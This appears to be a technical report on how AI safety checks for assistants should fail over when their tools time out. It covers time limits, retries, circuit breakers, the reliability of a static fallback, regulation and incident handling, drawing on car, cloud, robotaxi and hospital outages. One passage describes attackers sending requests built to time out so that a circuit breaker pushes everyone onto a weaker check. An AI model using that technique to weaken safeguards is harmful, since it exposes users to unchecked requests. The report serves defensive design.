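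An operator could set a deadline for an AI safety check in the same way, though this is an inference from car engineering. Suppose an assistant submits a payment while the check is still running. If the bank allows cancellation for 30 seconds and cancelling takes 2 seconds, the check has 28 seconds to reach a verdict, with or without its tools. An email leaves at once, so its interval is close to zero and the check has to hold the email back until it reaches a verdict. Because the interval is a minimum, the operator should plan for the bank that completes payments fastest.

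The difficult part is deciding when harm begins. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but usually judge the start of the hazard subjectively. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. AI operators probably have a harder job, because a misleading answer doesn't start to do damage at an obvious moment, such as the settlement time of a payment.

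### Adding up the time

Once the deadline is known, the operator can add up the longest time a request could wait. If the check makes *n* attempts with a time limit of *t* each, waits a total of *w* between them, and then runs a static check that takes *s*, the request waits up to

*nt* + *w* + *s*.

Three attempts of 2 seconds each, waits of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and a static check of 0.05 seconds take 6.65 seconds in total. A single attempt of 0.5 seconds plus the same check takes 0.55 seconds.

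This sum is easy to get wrong for an agentic evaluation because the safety model may call several tools. If each of three lookups gets three attempts, the wait grows to 19.85 seconds, plus the model's time between calls. A single deadline for the whole evaluation avoids this because the program can run the static check when time is short, however many lookups remain.

The operator also needs to know what the time limit covers. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a service with a limit of about 20 milliseconds that normally caused no trouble. A few calls timed out after each software release because the limit included the time new servers took to set up a secure connection. The team eventually had each server open its connections before it received any traffic.

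AWS usually chooses a time limit by first setting an acceptable rate of false timeouts, which are calls that would have succeeded with a little more time. If that rate is 0.1%, the limit is just long enough for 99.9% of normal calls to finish. AWS adds extra time for slow internet connections, and for services whose calls all take nearly the same time, because a tiny slowdown there could push many calls over the limit.

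In the invented service, which makes one lookup per request, 360 requests an hour would go to the fallback if 0.1% of lookups triggered the switch. If the fallback is the static check, it blocks about 9 more harmless requests an hour and lets through one more harmful request roughly every 18 hours. If the service fails closed, it blocks all 360. A service with a decent static check can therefore use a much tighter time limit than one without.

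The same is true of retries. If half of the second attempts succeed, retrying keeps 180 requests an hour from going to the fallback. That prevents 180 blocked requests an hour if the service fails closed, but only four or five if it uses the static check. Retrying still makes sense for a dropped connection because it takes little time.

### Requests that pile up

Slow lookups also affect users whose requests are harmless and simple, because every waiting request occupies memory, a connection and often a thread, one of the limited number of tasks a program can run at once. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of requests in progress as the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At 100 requests a second, it gives these figures:

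| Situation | Time per request | Requests in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.3 s | 30 |
| Outage, three attempts of 2 s | 6.65 s | 665 |
| Outage, one attempt of 0.5 s | 0.55 s | 55 |
| Outage, straight to the static check | 0.05 s | 5 |

Suppose the service has room for 200 requests at a time. With three attempts, it fills up about two seconds into the outage. After that it can finish only about 30 requests a second (200 divided by 6.65) and has to turn away the other 70, so an operator who chose three attempts to be thorough would lose most of the service because one tool failed. With one attempt, the service never comes close to its limit.

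### Apple's certificate check in November 2020

A slow tool can do more damage than one that fails outright. On 12 November 2020, as Apple was releasing a new version of macOS, Big Sur, the server that handled its certificate checks stopped responding properly. Macs used this server to check, through OCSP, whether Apple had revoked the certificate of an app's developer. Because the check could happen whenever someone opened an app, apps hung on launch for many Mac users, including some on older versions of macOS.

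Daring Fireball (2020), a technology blog, explains that Apple designed the lookup to fail gracefully when a Mac had no network connection, since otherwise nobody could open an app offline. The design apparently did not account for a server that was reachable but did not respond. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, traced the problem to the lookup. AppleInsider's *Apple system issue causing app install runtime problems* reported that he found apps opened normally again if users blocked the connection to the server or took their Macs offline.

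A Mac with no internet connection got an error at once and could then open the app, but when the server didn't respond, the error came only after a time limit expired. Pixel Envy's *Server Issues During Big Sur's Launch Goobered Up Other MacOS Versions* describes one app that took half a minute to open. The outage lasted about an hour according to The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020), and a few hours according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021). With a half-second limit on the lookup, the same fault would have delayed each launch by about half a second.

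This is a reason to test an AI safety check's fallback with a tool that accepts connections but never replies, as well as with one that is switched off. A check that handles a switched-off tool perfectly could still stall while waiting for a reply.

### Retry storms

Retries can also prevent a failed tool from recovering. In an example from AWS, a customer's call passes through five layers of services, and each layer makes three attempts. When the database at the bottom starts to fail, it receives up to 243 (3⁵) calls for every original one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that such overload spreads because the remaining copies of a service have to take a failed copy's traffic, which makes them more likely to fail too.

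Suppose the safety check handles 100 requests a second, and the threat list can process 120 queries a second. The list takes queries in order, including those whose sender has stopped waiting. A brief fault leaves it with a backlog of several seconds. If the check makes up to three attempts per request, it sends up to 300 queries a second. The backlog grows, every reply arrives after the 2-second limit, and the check keeps retrying after the original fault has gone. If the check makes only one attempt, the backlog shrinks by 20 queries a second until the list recovers. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* warns that backlogs from retries can cause this kind of lasting overload, which engineers call a metastable failure.

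The standard remedies are to wait longer after each failed attempt, add a random delay so that callers don't all retry together, and cap the number of attempts. AWS also recommends retrying at only one layer. An earlier version of its guidance, *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), suggests zero or one retry for services low in the stack, where a threat-list lookup usually sits.

Few operators control every layer above their safety check. Claude Code, for example, retries some failed model requests up to 10 times, waiting longer each time, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a company's gateway tried the first request and each retry three times, one request could become 33 calls.

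### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker avoids both the waiting and the extra load. It has three states. While it is closed, lookups go to the tool and the program counts failures. If too many fail within a set period, the breaker opens and requests go straight to the fallback. After a pause, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial lookups through. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a set number of consecutive successes closes the breaker again, and a single failure reopens it.

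Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) gives the default circuit breaker settings for the company's .NET programming platform. The breaker opens when at least 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds, provided there were at least 100 calls in that time, and it stays open for 5 seconds. If the invented service's threat list failed completely and each lookup had one 0.5-second attempt, this breaker would open after about 3.5 seconds. Microsoft suggests raising the threshold to 50% or more when the tool's owner gives no guidance. At 50%, the breaker would take about 15 seconds to open.

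A breaker doesn't make up for a long time limit, because it can't count a timeout until the limit has expired. With 2-second attempts, the service with room for 200 requests would already be full when the breaker recorded its first failure.

A breaker that is too sensitive hurts users when little is wrong. At a 10% failure rate, nine in ten lookups still succeed, but opening the breaker moves all of those requests to the weaker check. An attacker might open it on purpose by sending requests designed to time out. With a 10% threshold, about a dozen extra requests a second could put everyone on static evaluation, compared with about 100 at a 50% threshold. Microsoft recommends separate breakers for different services and endpoints. A separate breaker for each customer account could also limit this attack, though that is an inference.

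If the breaker opens too slowly, requests keep waiting for a tool that will not reply. It may also never open. Microsoft's breakers count calls separately on each machine. If the invented service ran on 40 machines, each would make about 75 lookups in 30 seconds, fewer than the default minimum of 100, and no breaker would open however long the outage lasted. To avoid this, Microsoft advises lengthening the period or lowering the minimum until more than half of the periods contain enough calls.

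The length of the pause also matters. In the invented service, using the static check for 5 seconds blocks about 12 more harmless requests than the full check would, and over ten minutes it blocks about 1,500 more.

Anthropic uses a circuit breaker with a long pause for a safety check in one of its products. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature that lets a company's own security server allow or deny each prompt before a Claude model processes it. If the server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and either blocks every request subject to inspection or lets them all through uninspected, depending on what the company chose. According to *Configure Inference hooks*, automatic tests of the server start 10 minutes later and run at most about once a minute, and one valid verdict resets the breaker.

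Anthropic's tests use an invented prompt, so no user's request depends on a server that may still be broken. But a server that recovers after 30 seconds still goes unused for at least ten minutes unless an administrator resets the breaker. Changing any of the feature's settings after the breaker trips also cancels the automatic recovery, and an administrator could easily change one while trying to fix the problem.

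Dropped connections and failed address lookups don't count towards tripping Anthropic's breaker, because the network fault could be on Anthropic's side. A breaker also wouldn't normally react to a silent fault, such as an empty threat list returned with a success code.

AWS is sceptical of circuit breakers because they give a system a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. It prefers a token bucket, in which each retry uses a token and tokens return at a fixed rate. This limits retry storms, but each request still waits for its first attempt to time out. That may be acceptable for a safety check with a half-second timeout, since 55 requests in progress is not many more than the usual 30. A breaker is more useful when the timeout has to be long, for example when the tool is a second model that often takes several seconds.

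### Running the static check on every request

Another approach removes most of the switch. The program starts the static check and the full check at the same time and stores the static verdict as provisional. If the full check finishes before the deadline, its verdict replaces the provisional one. Otherwise, the provisional verdict applies.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* makes the general case for this design. Its main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. To show delivery times, each web server kept recent answers in a cache and queried a central database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, and the load locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost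 only the delivery times.

A static check that makes a model call could fail in a similar way if it normally receives no traffic and suddenly gets 100 requests a second. If the static check runs on every request, its load stays the same when the tool fails. The operator also finds out within minutes if the static check stops working, and can compare its verdicts each day with those of the full check.

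The gain in speed is small when the static check is fast. In the invented service, a request would wait 0.5 seconds instead of 0.55. The gain would be larger if the static check took a second or more. A circuit breaker can still help, because without one each request waits until the deadline in case the full check finishes.

The main cost is computing power. Fixed rules that run in a few milliseconds add almost nothing, but a model call on every request could be expensive. Keeping the static check idle would save nearly the whole amount for an operator who pays per call. An operator who owns the machines would save less, because it needs enough of them for an outage anyway.

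The operator also has to decide which result to use when the two checks disagree. Using the full check's result if it has finished is better than blocking whenever either check flags a problem. Blocking on either flag would raise the hypothetical service's false-block rate from 0.5% to at least 3%, even when every tool is working.

AWS goes further and suggests choosing at random between the two results, so that both paths stay in use. That suits two equally good sources of data, but in a safety check, an even split would raise the average miss rate from 5% to 12.5%. Using the static verdict for only 1% of requests would do much less harm, adding about 90 false blocks an hour and one miss every two hours. However, comparing stored verdicts gives most of the same information without affecting users.

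### Time limits in guardrail products

Published time limits for AI safety checks are mostly measured in seconds. The table includes two hook products, which run a check when a coding agent is about to act. One comes from Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, and the other is a Rust toolkit documented on docs.rs.

| Product | What has to wait | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Inference hooks | Each prompt and, if switched on, each set of tool calls | 5 s by default, adjustable from 1 ms to 10 s |
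| Hadrian, checking before the model runs | The prompt | 5 s in an example |
| Hadrian, checking while the model runs | The model's reply | 1 s in an example |
| Enkrypt AI's guardrail for Claude Code | The agent's action | 15 s by default |
| Rust toolkit for Claude Code hooks | The agent's action | 30 s by default |

By comparison, Palo Alto Networks' firewall waits 100 milliseconds for a lookup. The limits probably differ partly because a security server may have to read a whole conversation, while the firewall looks up one name. A 30-second limit is also less of a problem on one developer's computer than in a shared service, where 100 requests a second would leave 3,000 waiting.

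Anthropic's limit covers the whole exchange, including the connection and any retry. Anthropic retries only once, after 100 milliseconds, and only if the connection attempt failed. But each verdict has its own limit. When a user's prompt leads to one tool call, the security server may have to approve the prompt, the call and its result, so a server that doesn't respond could delay the user by 15 seconds before the breaker opens.

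The time limits in Hadrian's examples can conflict. One example limits the whole check to 5 seconds. Another allows a custom moderation service 3 seconds per attempt and two retries, which adds up to at least 9 seconds if every attempt times out. If an operator copied both and the 5-second limit covered the retries, the check would time out during the second attempt and the third would never start.

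The effect of a short time limit depends on what happens when it expires. Hadrian blocks the request by default. Anthropic's initial setting and the Rust toolkit both let it through, so each false timeout leaves a request or action unchecked. Anthropic advises companies to set the lowest limit their server can reliably meet. A company that keeps the initial setting should probably leave a wider margin than one that blocks, because too short a limit would skip checks to save users only a second or two.

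The vendors chose all of these limits themselves. No source reviewed here cites a law or standard that sets a failover time for AI safety checks, although engineering guides and product manuals might not mention one. ISO 26262 would not provide a number either, because engineers using it work out the interval for each hazard.

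## How reliable the fallback must be

Switching quickly to the static check does not help if the check fails to start. When the main path breaks, operators notice quickly because requests fail and users complain. A fallback normally handles no traffic, so its failure can go unnoticed for months until someone needs it.

In the invented service, an access key might expire. The policy team might ban a new kind of payment without anyone updating the static check's prompt. A new release of the assistant might put attachments in a separate field that the static check doesn't read. Or traffic might grow from 40 requests a second to 100 while the fallback's machines can still handle only 40.

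An expired key stops the static check. An old prompt or an ignored field is harder to notice, because the check still returns verdicts but misses more than when the operator measured it.

### A fault that only a test can find

Industrial plants have the same problem with equipment such as an emergency valve, which may sit unused for years before it has to close. Safety engineers estimate the chance that it won't work with a simple formula. If dormant faults arise at an average rate λ and the operator tests every *T*, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

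PFD ≈ λ*T*/2.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives this version in its guidance *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*. HSE takes it from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The chance that a fault is present is zero just after a successful test and rises to about λ*T* just before the next one, so the average is half of λ*T*. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also describes this average as the share of a test interval during which the function is down.

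If the static check develops one dormant fault every two years on average, λ is 0.5 a year. The formula then gives a PFD of 0.25 with yearly tests and about 0.021 with monthly tests. As *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* points out, such approximations hold only for very small failure rates. The exact average for a constant fault rate is 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), which gives 0.21 for yearly tests and still about 0.021 for monthly ones. The static check would fail in about one in five outages with yearly tests and one in fifty with monthly tests.

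HSE restricts the formula to functions that are needed at most once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. The formula also assumes quick repairs. A threat list may fail much more often than once a year, but each outage then also tests the static check, provided someone records whether the check ran and repairs it if it didn't. If the list failed briefly every week, the static check would be broken in only about 1% of outages even without planned tests, so planned tests matter most when the tool rarely fails.

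None of the sources reviewed here gives a fault rate for the fallback of an AI safety check, so operators have to estimate λ from their own tests. A year of successful monthly tests is weak evidence that the rate is low. With a true rate of three faults a year, there would still be a 5% chance of a year without one, and the PFD would be about 0.125. Ruling out a rate above 0.5 faults a year with 95% confidence would take six years without a fault.

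The constant rate is also a rough assumption for software, which mostly breaks when something around it changes. A test after every release would probably find many faults sooner than a test on the first of each month. Expiry dates are known in advance, so a calendar reminder can prevent faults caused by expiry.

### Tests that miss some faults

The formula assumes that each test reveals every dormant fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic" for many industrial applications, because engineers often can't safely disturb a running process to test its protection.

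Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a white paper from a maker of industrial control systems, gives a version for imperfect tests. If the tests find a share *c* of the faults, and the others remain for the fallback's whole lifetime *L*, then

PFD ≈ *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L*/2.

If monthly tests find 90% of faults and the operator replaces the static check every three years, the PFD is about 0.094, more than four times the earlier figure. Daily tests would reduce it only to about 0.076, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the tests never find. For example, a test that sends a single request will reveal an expired key but not a lack of capacity, however often the operator repeats it. Adding a test at full load would help much more.

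### Time without either check

A tool that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year. If the fallback fails independently of the tool, multiplying those hours by the fallback's probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives the time each year when neither check is working. That time is about 11 minutes if the fallback is tested monthly and the tests find every fault.

The result changes if one event can disable both the tool and the static check. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the tool's downtime comes from such events. Those events alone leave the service without either check for about 53 minutes a year, and testing the static check more often won't reduce that.

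| Tests of the static check | Minutes a year without either check, no shared causes | With 10% of downtime from shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 112 | 153 |
| Monthly | 11 | 62 |
| Daily | 0.4 | 53 |

An operator who already tests monthly would reduce the time without a working check by about 10 minutes a year by testing daily, but by about 26 minutes by halving the shared causes of failure. During those 53 minutes without a working check, the hypothetical service would receive about 315,000 requests, of which about 315 would be harmful. The operator therefore also needs a rule for whether to block or allow requests when neither check works.

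Adding a second fallback doesn't solve this by itself. Yokogawa's formula for a redundant pair, assuming tests that find every fault, is

PFD ≈ (1 − β)²λ²*T*²/3 + βλ*T*/2,

where β is the share of faults that affect both parts. With monthly tests and the same fault rate, two fully independent static checks would have a PFD of about 0.0006. If 10% of their faults were shared, it would be about 0.0026, and the shared faults would account for four fifths of it.

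### What a tool and its fallback may share

An AI safety check and its fallback can share several things that make a common-cause failure possible:

| Shared part | How one event stops both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | A power or network fault takes down the threat list and the static check's machines | Run the static check in another region, or on the same machines as the assistant |
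| Model provider | The safety model and the static check's single model call fail together | Use fixed rules or a classifier on the operator's own machines |
| Credentials | A key expires, or the provider suspends the account that both use | Use separate accounts and keys with different expiry dates |
| Configuration push | A faulty update reaches both within minutes | Update one, wait, and then update the other |

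If the static check runs on the same machines as the assistant, a failure of those machines stops both, so there are no requests to check. It is therefore safer for a check to share parts with the service it protects than with the tool it replaces.

A configuration push is easy to overlook because it can affect regions and machines that otherwise have nothing in common. The oversized file behind Cloudflare's November 2025 outage reached its network through such a push. A company's own emergency changes can also affect otherwise unrelated machines if engineers apply them everywhere at once.

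Heavy demand can also be a shared cause of failure, because the event that disables a tool may send the fallback far more work than it has ever had.

### San Francisco's power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a fixed rule that works without the light. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

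In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were dark from noon but caused its cars no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

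Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing suggests this is the number of stops, including repeat stops by some cars.

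The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the fixed rule usually worked, but the remaining cases did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. City officials also had trouble reaching the company. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

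Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That can be plenty when cars seldom need help. But if each answer took 30 seconds, a figure chosen for illustration, 70 agents could answer only 140 requests a minute. If 300 cars in one city each asked for help every two minutes, they would make 150 requests a minute, which would exceed that capacity even if no car in any other city needed help.

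The power cut may also have weakened the human fallback in other ways. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from the company. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests, but also says the company started recalling cars at about 3 pm because of power failures at its own facilities.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help if they could start within minutes.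 Waymo has also made changes that reduce the need for them. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert.

By inference, an AI safety check's fallback should have enough capacity for the worst outage, not just an average day. This matters most if the static check refers uncertain cases to people. If it referred only 1% of the invented service's requests, reviewers would receive 60 a minute. A small outage or a test with light traffic could go well without reaching the limit of what reviewers can handle.

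### Amazon's case against fallbacks

All this makes a fallback look like a lot of work for something that may fail anyway. AWS goes further, saying that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks because they often make outages worse. A fallback is usually worse than the main path in some way, since otherwise it would be the main path. Switching to it therefore adds a new problem just when something else has gone wrong.

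AWS gives the example of a program that runs out of fast memory and switches to slower storage. The program then runs slowly on a machine that was already short of memory, and it may slow down other programs that need the same storage. Writing error messages can also overload a machine if there are thousands a second and it wasn't sized for them. A safety check that logs every missing verdict could have this problem during an outage.

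An Amazon outage in about 2001 shows why testing a fallback may not be enough. When the website's caches failed, every web server fell back to one database. Engineers had added the caches because that database couldn't handle the website's traffic, so the fallback could work only while most of the caches were healthy. Switching off one cache in a test would not have revealed this.

The argument applies only partly to safety checks. Amazon could have stopped showing delivery times and continued to sell products. A safety check has to do something with each request, so even blocking or allowing everything is a fallback, though one with very little that can decay. If the static check fails to start and the program then blocks requests, the operator is no worse off than without one, apart from the work of building it. The danger is a fallback that overloads something else or allows requests under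 outdated rules. Keeping the static check simple and separate is a better response to that danger than going without one.

AWS also suggests ways to avoid needing a fallback, the most direct of which is to make the main path more reliable. If the threat list were available 99.99% of the time instead of 99.9%, every figure in the table of minutes would fall to a tenth of its value, assuming the share from common causes stayed the same. Improving the main path may be cheaper than a fallback if a better database is available, but an operator who rents the tool from another company may have no control over its reliability.

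Another way is to deliver data before the program needs it. AWS sends temporary access credentials to its customers' servers in advance, and they remain valid for many hours, so a brief fault in the delivery system has no effect. A local copy of the threat list protects a safety check in the same way, if the copy is recent enough.

If a fallback is essential, AWS recommends using it as often as possible. Running the static check on every request would reveal many faults within minutes, so the time to repair them would matter more than the time between tests. If a fault occurred every two years and took four hours to find and fix, the static check would be unavailable about 0.02% of the time. Running it on every request doesn't remove shared causes of failure, and a fault that still produces plausible verdicts could go unnoticed for longer.

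### Setting a target

The operator can now estimate how much a more reliable fallback is worth. Suppose the invented service fails open when neither check works. A harmful request that arrives during an outage then passes if the static check isn't running or if it runs and misses the request. With a miss rate of 20%, the results are:

| Condition of the static check | Chance that it doesn't run | Harmful requests that pass during outages |
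|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0% | 20% |
| Monthly tests, no shared causes | 2.1% | 21.7% |
| Monthly tests, 10% of downtime from shared causes | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| Yearly tests, no shared causes | 21% | 37% |

Testing monthly instead of yearly makes a large difference. After that, removing shared causes of failure would prevent more misses than any further increase in testing. Once the PFD is about 2%, making the static check perfectly reliable would lower the overall miss rate by less than two percentage points, while reducing the check's own miss rate from 20% to 15% would lower it by about five. A PFD of 1% or 2% seems good enough for this service. A service with a much better static check, or one that does serious damage when it stops, would have reason to aim for a lower PFD.

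IEC 61508 provides a scale for comparison. As exida, a safety certification company, explains, the standard uses average PFD to define its safety integrity levels (SILs), which differ by a factor of ten. For functions that are needed no more than once a year, the bands are:

| Level | Average PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | At most 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 |
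| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | At most 1 in 10,000 |

Under IEC 61508, engineers choose the safety integrity level for each safety function according to how much risk the function has to remove. A probability of failure on demand in the right band is only one of the requirements for that level. For functions needed more than once a year, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

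With monthly tests and no shared causes of failure, the static check has a PFD of 0.021, which is within the SIL 1 band. If shared causes account for 10% of downtime, the PFD rises to 0.119, which is too high even for SIL 1. Both figures measure only whether the check runs. If a miss also counts as a failure, a check that misses 20% of harmful requests falls short of SIL 1 even if it always starts, so advertising it as SIL 1 based on its uptime would be misleading. The bands are still useful for deciding how reliably the check should start.

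### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no comparable scale. Its Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is one way to comply. The article does not specify a PFD or a maximum switching time.

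*Recital 75*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. Failing closed seems to fit this description, while a static check is closer to a backup plan. Neither text says which is preferable.

Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system performs. This could plausibly cover an attack that forces a safety check onto a weaker fallback. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article does not specify whether that includes accuracy in degraded mode, but if a system's miss rate rises from 5% to 20% without its tools, customers would understand its accuracy much better if the provider stated both figures.

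These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, so they will not cover many assistants and their safety checks. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cooley, a law firm, the change took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which could eventually give providers a numerical target.

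## Running the incident and returning to normal

After the switch to the static check, people have to decide how long to run on it, which functions to turn off and when to bring the full check back. Most of these decisions are easier to make before an outage, because during one, traffic keeps arriving while people decide.

### The first minutes

On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service behind all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers' requests failed with overload errors for almost two hours. Seventeen minutes after the errors began, automated monitoring alerted engineers, who reversed the change and added capacity.

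The hypothetical service would receive 102,000 requests in 17 minutes, so a program has to make the first switch, following rules people agreed on beforehand. A person can then confirm or change it.

The alert should reach someone who can repair the threat list and someone responsible for the safety policy. If one person has both jobs, that person will probably be too busy with the repair to consider whether the assistant should still be sending mail. Support staff need the alert too, since blocked users will contact them first.

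### Who decides, and for how long

*Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, an Austrian study based on the views of hospital experts, calls for explicit responsibility for "go/no-go" decisions when a laboratory's computer system is down. For an AI safety check, it seems sensible to let anyone on duty make the service stricter but let only a named person loosen it, because a mistaken block is usually easier to undo than a mistaken pass.

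Running on the static check for an hour lets through about 54 more harmful requests than the full check would and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. If the operator wants someone to reconsider after 30 extra misses, the first decision should expire after about half an hour. In the earlier attack example, where 1% of requests were harmful and the static check missed 80% of them, the service would reach 30 extra misses in 40 seconds. A half-hour limit would be far too long in that case, so attacks need a separate trigger for review.

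The rules for the invented service might look like this:

| Event | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The threat list fails two test queries in a row | Run the static check and hold mail that contains links | The program |
| Static mode has lasted 30 minutes | Renew it for up to an hour, or withdraw more functions | The person responsible for the safety policy |
| Someone suspects a deliberate attack | Apply the stricter threshold and stop payments | Anyone on duty |
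| The static check stops giving verdicts, or the program cannot record them | Stop everything except summaries of web pages | The program |
| An engineer wants to let unchecked mail or payments through | Keep blocking unless a named manager agrees | The named manager |

If nobody renews static mode, the program should withdraw the risky functions automatically. Otherwise a temporary mode could run for days because everyone assumes someone else is watching it. Some outages do last several days. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes one in a Swedish county of 457,000 people, with no clear timetable for a repair.

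A person must also be able to force the switch when the automatic test wrongly reports that the tool is healthy. Google Cloud describes a power failure at a British data centre in October 2026 in which staff could not do this at first. A cable fault cut the only power feed in use. The second feed was disconnected for repairs, but its cable was still live on the far side of the open breaker. The controllers detected that voltage and did not start the generators. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller rejected the command because of the same reading. The batteries ran out before staff could finish moving the site to a standby supply.

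An AI operator could have the same problem if a tool returns an empty threat list with a success code. If the manual switch works only when the program has detected a fault, an engineer who finds the empty list by hand can't use the switch.

### Hospitals without their computer systems

Hospitals have long experience of losing automated checks, but they do not always follow their own procedures when it happens. Researchers searched 80,381 reports of patient-safety events and found 76 that explicitly described an event during a failure of the electronic record system. In 35 (46%), staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. In 21 (28%), they carried out the procedure successfully. Laboratory orders and results accounted for 37 events, and medication for 11. These figures don't measure how often procedures fail in general, because staff rarely file a safety report about an outage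 that goes well.

Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience of a major healthcare IT breakdown?*, studied a large English hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks in 2016. Two to five months later, they interviewed nine staff and board members and held a focus group with seven junior doctors.

The hospital had no agreed organisation-wide crisis plan and at first underestimated how long the outage would last. Staff blamed the underestimate partly on how often hospital computer systems fail, which is a reason not to alert an AI operator's staff to every brief timeout. The laboratory normally processed about 2,000 blood samples a day and struggled to handle that many on paper, so managers told wards to send only urgent requests.

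The computer system had also checked the integrity of samples automatically. A consultant pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment because those checks were missing during the outage, though the patient came to no harm. The hospital's formal review of its incident reports concluded that the outage had harmed nobody, but junior doctors gave examples of patients whose safety had been, or could have been, at risk. An AI operator that relies on complaints to measure the damage from an outage could underestimate it in the same way.

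Surgeons reported fewer problems. The board and senior clinicians had given them a flow chart for deciding which operations could go ahead. They cancelled planned operations that needed a blood transfusion unless the patient's life was at risk, and prioritised patients who needed no blood when scheduling. One surgeon said they would not have started a case that might in theory need a transfusion.

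By inference, an AI agent should not start a task in static mode if a later step will need the missing tool. If the assistant is not allowed to send links, it should refuse the invoice job at the start rather than stop after changing the accounts.

Senior doctors were also more comfortable than junior ones working without routine blood tests. They had trained when fewer tests were available and had the authority to decide that a test was unnecessary. Junior doctors could not see a patient's earlier results, so they sometimes could not tell whether an abnormal value was new. They suspected that some patients had received unnecessary treatment. Inexperienced reviewers who take over from a safety check might likewise block too much.

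A planned outage at another hospital went more smoothly. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown that began at 2 am, with 1,936 inpatients. The hospital had announced it in advance and provided a standby prescribing system. Staff used that system to issue 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to complete. Because the overnight load was light, the outage provides little evidence of how the standby system would perform in a sudden failure at noon.

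Even well-managed downtime can slow care. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. The differences are small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### What users see

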